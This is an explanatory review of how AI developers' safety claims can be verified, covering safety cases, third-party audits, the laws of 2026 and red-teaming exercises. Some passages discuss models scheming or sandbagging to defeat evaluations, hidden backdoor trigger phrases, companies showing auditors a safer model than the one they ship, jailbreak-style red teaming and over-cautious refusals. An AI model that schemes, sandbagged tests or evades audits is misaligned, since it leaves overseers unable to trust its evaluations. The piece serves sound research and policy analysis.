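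She gives the example of OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could do dangerous things. Astra sometimes refused a task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so its results were more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 70% under OpenAI's rule but 30% if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI's documentation doesn't identify it as a value judgement.

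The 2020 report replies that regulation is also necessary. It says governments will have to limit some uses of AI where the safeguards are inadequate and ensure that developers provide evidence about important claims. It also predicts that the mechanisms will help outsiders make more specific demands. This answers the objection in principle, but none of the ten recommendations is for a law that would let someone other than the developer choose the claims.

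Governments had only partly filled this gap by late 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no definition of acceptable risk from AI, no independent verification of safety claims and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. In the United States, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' own safety rules sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority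 to make decisions.

Martino Lena and the British committee disagree about how much a regulator should decide. She wants regulators to list the points at which developers make value judgements, and to require companies to explain their choices at each one, without dictating the answers. She thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong aim when the technology changes so fast. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Martino Lena's approach would be easier to keep up to date, but a company could explain a reckless choice clearly and still go ahead with it.

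### Safety cases for advanced AI

Since 2020, researchers have adapted the assurance case to the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a particular deployment would be safe enough. One common type is the "inability" argument, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes as a case that the system cannot cause harm. This argument is appealing because the developer does not have to prove that the model has good intentions.

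Google DeepMind published such a case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The claim follows from two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of itself and its circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests.

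*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case. It praises the case as unusually explicit but finds that the top-level claim was too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" for the case, so the reviewers used their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

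Barrett and colleagues also challenged the first part of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The crash required no stealth, only access to a system that could send changes everywhere at once. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, is weaker because the loss falls well short of their own threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that oversight can fail without anyone hiding anything, but not how often it would miss deliberate sabotage.

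The reviewers' assessment of the tests illustrates the trade-off between narrow and broad claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, and the model might also do better with tools or a longer memory. The reviewers added that industries such as aviation never rely only on testing a product, but also examine how the organisation builds and runs it.

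It isn't clear whether DeepMind used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. They could examine the argument only because DeepMind had published it, and they worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs. When a company has good reason to keep some evidence secret, they recommend that it disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers.

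## Audits of AI developers by outside parties

A company that cannot publish the evidence for its claims can still show it to outsiders who keep the details secret and report their conclusions. Accountants review company finances this way, and the first recommendation of the 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, is to work out how to do the same for AI. The report defines auditing as a structured process for judging whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. In a *third-party audit*, an independent outside body makes that judgment.

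### The 2020 proposal

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Publishing it might expose trade secrets or personal data, or help someone misuse a system. But secrecy also lets a developer avoid scrutiny, so the 2020 report proposes giving auditors privileged access to the secret material.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes four forms auditing could take. A government could give an independent body the power to police and punish developers, or government agencies could do all the auditing themselves. Private expert organisations, alone or in groups, could audit developers. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results, although outsiders would still depend on what it chose to reveal.

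The 2020 report suggests that auditors could examine how well a system protects privacy, how its makers tested it for safety, security or ethical problems, and where the data and labour behind it came from. They might check self-driving cars and medical systems for safety, and search engines for harmful bias. They could compare a developer's conduct with its own claims or with an independent standard. An independent standard would prevent a developer from passing just by choosing easy claims.

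The 2020 report lists the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as possible ways to pay for audits, but doesn't choose among them. It also discusses how to keep auditors honest. In accounting, companies prefer auditors with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. A government could also license AI auditors, but according to the report, one licence probably couldn't cover such a varied field.

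The 2020 report recommended only a task force to research options for auditing, because nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems and a legal duty to undergo audits would have been hard to define. The task force was to choose the first uses of AI to audit, find ways to protect intellectual property, and decide how far to standardise audits of a changing technology. Several developers and countries could then use the same process. The recommendation was addressed to "a coalition of stakeholders", so nobody in particular was responsible for convening the task force.

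The proposal draws heavily on research on internal audits, which a company's own employees carry out. The 2020 report cites *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, for lessons from other industries. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, divided an internal audit into five stages: deciding its scope, mapping the system and the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Employees can do all this before a product launches and with full access to the system, but their employer can ignore or suppress the results. Companies have a harder time silencing outside auditors, though these auditors usually know less about the system.

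### Regulatory markets

The 2020 report suggests that a *regulatory market* could fund private auditing and connect it to government. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, two of the report's co-authors, had proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In such a market, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a certain level of safety. Private regulators compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight, and each developer has to buy the services of one. The government licenses the regulators and checks that they achieve the outcomes.

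Suppose a government decides that self-driving cars may cause at most one death per 100 million miles. One private regulator might inspect the software, while another might demand a billion miles of simulated driving. The government can compare the crash records of the cars each regulator approved, so it doesn't have to know in advance which method works better. It can also withdraw a regulator's licence if the cars it approved exceed the limit. Without this threat, carmakers would choose the most lenient regulator.

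The scheme is harder to apply to rare disasters. If ten developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there will be about one catastrophe a century. A lax regulator could let that risk rise tenfold and still probably get through five years without one. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

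*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites Adelard, the safety consultancy where co-author Heidy Khlaaf worked, as an example of a private body that could audit AI developers. It adds that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it.

### Who tests the leading models now

Rumman Chowdhury, who commented on drafts of the 2020 report, later said that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outsiders now do some of the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and concluded that audits, as they define the term, did not yet exist.

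Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested models before release. In a few cases, government testers have also seen internal company documents and a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Britain and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on common evaluation methods. Its ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes.

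Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. Most private evaluators get much less access than government institutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that most could only use a model as an ordinary customer would, and that only a few got early or privileged access. Evaluators typically tested a model once, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without giving evaluators access to test them again.

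Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers can strongly influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. Some companies' published documents mention outside evaluators without naming them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends much more openness, with maximum transparency by default and enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it.

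The companies describe outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says that a company's staff typically first assess what a model can do and then how well its safeguards work. Outsiders may help at both stages "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the decision to the company.

Besides testing models, METR has checked a company's reasoning by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues count this review among the first examples of an audit at the lowest level of their scale. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's models. Rival developers have the skill to do this, but they compete for the same customers.

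Outside parties' access to AI models widened in 2026. A US executive order in June provided for a government review of powerful models before their public release. PPC Land reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review, but that the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, which goes much further than testing a model through the public interface.

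### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Three come from software testing, and the fourth is access to information about how a company built and uses its system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's inputs | Ask test questions and try to provoke harmful answers |
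| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use this information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | All the model's parameters and internal calculations, and the ability to train it further | Search for failures more efficiently, study how the model works, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Trace problems to data or decisions and assess the company's precautions |

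Auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves when it reads a secret phrase of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ such phrases, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards bad behaviour, although this doesn't guarantee finding the phrase.

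Black-box tests can also mislead because an auditor cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a separate filter that blocks harmful ones. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that such safeguards can hide a model's full capabilities, and that query limits may leave too little data for a reliable result. Reading the model's chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal from an inability.

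*Fine-tuning*, or training a model a little further, is another way to find hidden abilities. If a model that refuses to write malicious software begins to write it well after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access* counts some of it as grey-box.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system under review. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access.

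The two positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum level of access and the other explains what that minimum leaves out. The right level depends on the claim being audited. Black-box access may be enough to find out whether a lending system treats women worse than men, because an auditor could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. It provides much weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous abilities, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions.

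The main argument against giving auditors deeper access is that secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Auditors could also work in secure rooms at the company, under legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. These precautions cost money, but with them a company could allow a thorough audit and still protect its secrets.

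### AVERI and its levels of assurance

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank trying to make third-party auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

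*Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared at the same time, covers auditing in far more detail than the 2020 report, which gave it only a few pages. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with outside standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fairness, one of the four subjects of the 2020 report, does not have its own category.

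They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale. A thief might steal it, or it might damage the company's own systems while employees are using it. Testing only the finished product reveals little about either danger. They would therefore let auditors interview staff, read records of decisions and see how the company divides its computing power among projects.

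Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Matches the best existing practice; relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Adds more secret information and a view of the whole company, and relies less on what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
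| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible; companies should run pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research |

The higher levels address what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in an interview for Lawfare, call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could give auditors a safer version of its model than the one its customers use. An auditor at AAL-1 would have to trust that the two versions were the same. That may be acceptable for a customer choosing a supplier, but two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty would need much stronger evidence.

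Private organisations would do most of the auditing, under rules set by government. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they prefer not to concentrate oversight in one institution. They also expect audits to have commercial benefits. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can advertise their products as safe. An audit would help customers and insurers tell the two developers apart, so the careful one might recover some of its costs.

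*Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, but according to its title page, only Brundage necessarily endorses every claim. Some of the organisations would also gain business or influence if auditing spread, which is a reason for caution about the paper's optimism over private auditors. It is less of a reason for caution about the paper's survey of current practice, which includes many criticisms of such organisations' work.

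### What laws and agreements require

By early December 2026 several laws dealt with outside assessment of advanced AI, but they varied widely in what they required.

| Rule | What it says about outside assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that sign the code agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions; the European Commission can run its own tests | Act in force for general-purpose models; signing the code is voluntary |
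| California SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A framework similar to SB 53 | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers must undergo an independent audit every year | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state will develop standards for auditors and keep a register of them | Enacted in 2026 |
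| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission must study how to license auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies will each hire an outside auditor | Voluntary; the deadline for hiring is 31 December |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | A federal regulator would oversee evaluations of frontier AI | Proposals before Congress |

The EU's code of practice requires a company to use outside evaluators unless its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception makes the requirement depend on how many evaluators there are. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission's testers access to a model's parameters, the machines that run it and everything the company's employees can see.

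In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. The law also gives government bodies ways to check what developers say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI, since disclosure is of little use to a government that can't assess what it receives.

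Illinois went furthest among the states. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois's SB 315 also regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results. According to the same article, California's new SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards, and the state's new AB 1405 bars anyone not on its register from offering an AI audit.

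Under the voluntary White House accord of September, an outside auditor should assess whether each company's safety controls work. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies set dates in December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

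The next date suggests that the first review will be thin. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor would have only a month to produce anything for the committee to read. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are also due on 31 January, so the auditor might have no standard to apply during that month.

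Congress had passed none of the three federal proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act.

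### What became of the task force

No one appears to have set up the task force as the 2020 report described it. Several organisations took up parts of its proposed work, most of them five or more years after the report.

AVERI's purpose is the closest to what the 2020 report recommended, since it studies how to conduct and fund audits. Brundage led both the report and the institute. But AVERI is a permanent non-profit, whereas the report recommended a coalition of developers, campaigners and policymakers. The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluators together. California's working groups under SB 813 are closer to the recommended form because the law calls for several kinds of stakeholder, but their job is to write standards for auditors in one state. These similarities do not show that California's legislators were following the 2020 report.

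Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an organisation of their own in September 2026, which would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body would solve the funding problem, but the money would come from the companies it tests.

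### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to stop. Arthur Andersen collapsed too. The Transparency Coalition sees this as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations. However, Arthur Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money, so fear for its reputation had not been enough to keep it honest.

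Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. The danger is greater in AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that lost one as a client over a harsh report might lose much of its business. The researchers propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

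An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no auditor would depend on a single client's fees. But the article suggests that the fund be started by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, and they could still cut their contributions if they disliked the results. A common fund would also not stop a company from withdrawing a critical evaluator's access. A law would have to guarantee that access.

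### Missing standards and false comfort

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire experts to look for serious weaknesses while another got a narrow review from the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. This gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications.

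One remedy, proposed by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is an "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's register is a more limited measure with a similar aim.

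Better supervision would not solve the scientific problem of designing valid tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that researchers still find it very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard written too early could therefore lock in a bad test, and a company could train its models to pass it.

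A favourable audit may also reassure people more than it should. The public tends to think a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Customers might similarly take a review of one model's hacking skills as approval of the whole company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues list possible support in court among the benefits of an audit for developers, but if the audit was shallow, that support could make it harder for victims to win compensation.

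They propose that each audit report state its level of assurance, what it covered and the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that it lapse when those conditions change. If a company gave its model access to the internet, for instance, a finding based on the offline version would no longer count. This would help careful readers such as insurers, but people who see only a company's advertisement that it has passed an audit would learn much less.

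### Findings that companies may ignore

An independent auditor's findings can be correct and still lead to no change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happened after outsiders reported problems. It covers 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

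Casper and his co-authors classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as having responded only if it published a specific measure and linked it to the finding. One that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as unresponsive. But outsiders cannot tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so even if some companies fixed problems privately, most of these findings got no answer that the public could check.

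Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, companies' responses, repairs and checks that the repairs worked. The White House accord makes a committee of each company's board responsible for making sure that the company fixes the problems its auditors identify. Board members can put more pressure on a chief executive than an evaluator can, but they have a duty to the shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a release.

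## Red teaming of AI systems

Both reports recommend *red teaming*, in which people take an attacker's point of view and search a system, plan or organisation for flaws. The 2018 report treats it as a way for developers to discover weaknesses. The 2020 report also treats it as evidence, since a developer that wants outsiders to believe its system is safe should be able to show how hard it has tried to break the system.

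### How the two reports differ

The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s, when a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Computer security later adopted the term. Brundage and colleagues explained in 2018 that a security red team consists of outside experts, the organisation's own staff or both. The team attacks the organisation's systems and working practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a blue team may try to stop it.

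Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to make red teaming a priority, especially for critical systems. They thought it suited two subjects particularly well. One was hacking with AI, where many of the dangers they described were still hypothetical, and an exercise could show how much skill an attack took. The other was the tendency of machine learning systems to fail on inputs designed to mislead them. Researchers had written many theoretical papers about this but had only just begun to test systems in use.

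The workshop participants thought red teaming was clearly valuable, but an appendix to the 2018 report lists basic questions they had not settled. They did not know who should run the exercises or what would motivate those people to do so. They also did not know whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system, or whether there were too many ways to attack one. Finally, they wondered how organisations could share what they learned without also teaching criminals.

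The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* presents red teaming as a response to "unknown unknowns", the risks that a system's makers have not thought of. People who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. The report adds that knowing a company has a red team may make outsiders trust its safety and security claims more, at least if effective methods exist and the company demonstrably uses them. This condition was hard to meet in 2020 because few AI developers had the relevant expertise.

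The 2020 report made a new proposal for a community of red teaming professionals from different companies, who would concentrate on one kind of AI, such as language models. They could publish good methods, study cases together and warn the whole industry about common weaknesses. Small companies could share the cost of a team they couldn't afford alone. Trade secrets would make this cooperation difficult. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, would gain a lot by pooling what they know, but they compete fiercely. The report suggested that companies unwilling to test together could at least share tools and information that weren't secret.

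### The steps of an exercise

Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early published study of language models, illustrates possible answers. In it, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own chat assistants. Their co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2018 report, and Amanda Askell, who had attended both workshops.

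| Step | What the organisers decide | What Ganguli and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which version of the system to test, and with which safeguards | Tested assistants of three sizes and four types, from almost no safeguards to special safety training |
| Threat model | Which attackers and harms to consider | Asked for anything offensive or harmful, and let the testers judge what counted |
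| Testers | Who takes part, with how much time, skill and access | Hired 324 Americans through websites for casual work; the testers did not know which assistant they had |
| Findings | How to record and grade results | Had testers rate their own success from 0 to 4, and had a separate model score the assistant's replies |
| Fixes | Who repairs the flaws, and how | Used testers' choices between pairs of replies to train the scoring model, then built two safer types of assistant with it |
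| Retest | Whether the repairs work | Had people attack the safer assistants too |
| Report | Who learns what, and what to withhold | Published the method and 38,961 attacks, after filtering out possible personal information |

The threat model determines whether the other steps are worth doing. For example, a bank testing a customer service chatbot might worry most about a fraudster with no technical training who wants to know another customer's balance. Testers who spend a week getting the chatbot to swear will find real faults, but they won't learn whether that fraudster could get the balance.

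Retesting matters because a repair may stop only the attacks the team has already tried. A repair may also make the system less useful. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a model became so cautious that it refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

### What the 2022 study found

The assistants that were hardest to attack wrote 16 possible replies and kept the least harmful ones. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that these assistants often stayed harmless by being evasive. They reported that assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types did not.

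That second result appears in the scoring model's scores but not in the testers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained these assistants to earn high scores from the same model, which would partly explain why they scored well.

People also disagreed about whether attacks had succeeded. The testers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Ganguli and colleagues then had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The statistic was 0.32 for ratings on the five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes or no. If raters would agree half the time by chance, 0.49 means they agreed about three-quarters of the time. Two companies could therefore report different success rates for equally safe models. Researchers were still working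 on the problem in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* appeared.

The study also partly answers the 2018 question of whether red teams find most serious flaws. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to earn money faster. None of the attacks tested whether the assistants would write malicious software, although the models had been trained on computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that are not among the study's 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that subject experts might have tried things the hired testers did not.

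Red teams can also miss rare failures. If a model fails once in every 10,000 conversations, a team that holds 1,000 ordinary conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. A service that handles a million conversations a day would fail about 100 times daily. A skilled red team improves its chances by searching where it expects trouble, but its success rate then no longer indicates how often ordinary users will encounter failures.

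### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023 the public could attack the leading companies' models at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the eight developers whose models took part. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* gives 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, had commented on drafts of the 2020 report.

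ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* gives the results for several of the tasks.

| What contestants tried to make the chatbot do | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get mathematics wrong | 76% |
| Give false information about geography | 61% |
| Give false information about the law | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias, for instance by praising only minority groups | 40% |
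| Describe one group of people as less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages do not measure how often chatbots go wrong, because contestants submitted only what they thought had worked. They made 2,702 submissions from more than 17,000 conversations. A chatbot that got one sum in a hundred wrong could still have a high success rate in the table if contestants submitted only the wrong answers.

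The results can't be used to rank companies either. The published conversations do not identify the developer, according to the organisers' summary, which OODA Loop reprints in *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra layers of protection. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the organisers needed the White House's help to persuade the companies to come, and that one organiser said the agreements were more restrictive than he would have liked.

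Judging was difficult too. When one chatbot said that doctors had more value than people in other professions, the judges disagreed about whether this counted as a failure. Some thought it was a reasonable comment on the work doctors do. Chowdhury thought the chatbot was ranking people, since not everyone has the same chance of becoming a doctor.

The companies still learned from the exercise about a weakness that a conventional security team might have missed. Contestants could easily get false answers by asking questions that contained a mistake. When one contestant's question called Qatar the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of iron ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. By contrast, a well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps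 worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

The next year's event was smaller and more methodical. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers examined one model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and reported flaws to a panel that included the model's safety staff. The panel paid for reports that showed a need to change the model's public documentation. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), all participants used Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

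### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

President Biden made red teaming part of federal policy on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, such as discriminatory outputs and the risk of misuse. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines.

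Companies developing the most powerful models had to give the government the results of their red team tests and describe what they had done to make the models safer. Until officials set a different threshold, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Before NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report any red teaming they had done on four dangers:

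- helping people to develop or obtain biological weapons
- finding and exploiting flaws in software
- using software to influence real or virtual events
- copying or spreading itself

This went further than the 2020 report, which recommended that companies run exercises and share methods but did not propose a legal duty to report results. However, the order did not set a pass mark, and the results went to the government rather than the public. In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) confirmed that companies had reported their test results to the Department of Commerce.

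President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months, but companies could still red team their models, and many had their own reasons to continue. That month, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

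According to CIO Dive, the Trump administration returned to government testing with its June 2026 executive order after Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the administration's view of the dangers. The order's 30-day review before release is voluntary, and Democrats pointed out that Trump had earlier rejected some of the order's main ideas.

In August the White House settled how it would test models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because a company could train a model to do well on them. But if the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which dangers the tests cover or how a model could fail. In October the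 Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to rely entirely on "institutional faith".

### One name for many practices

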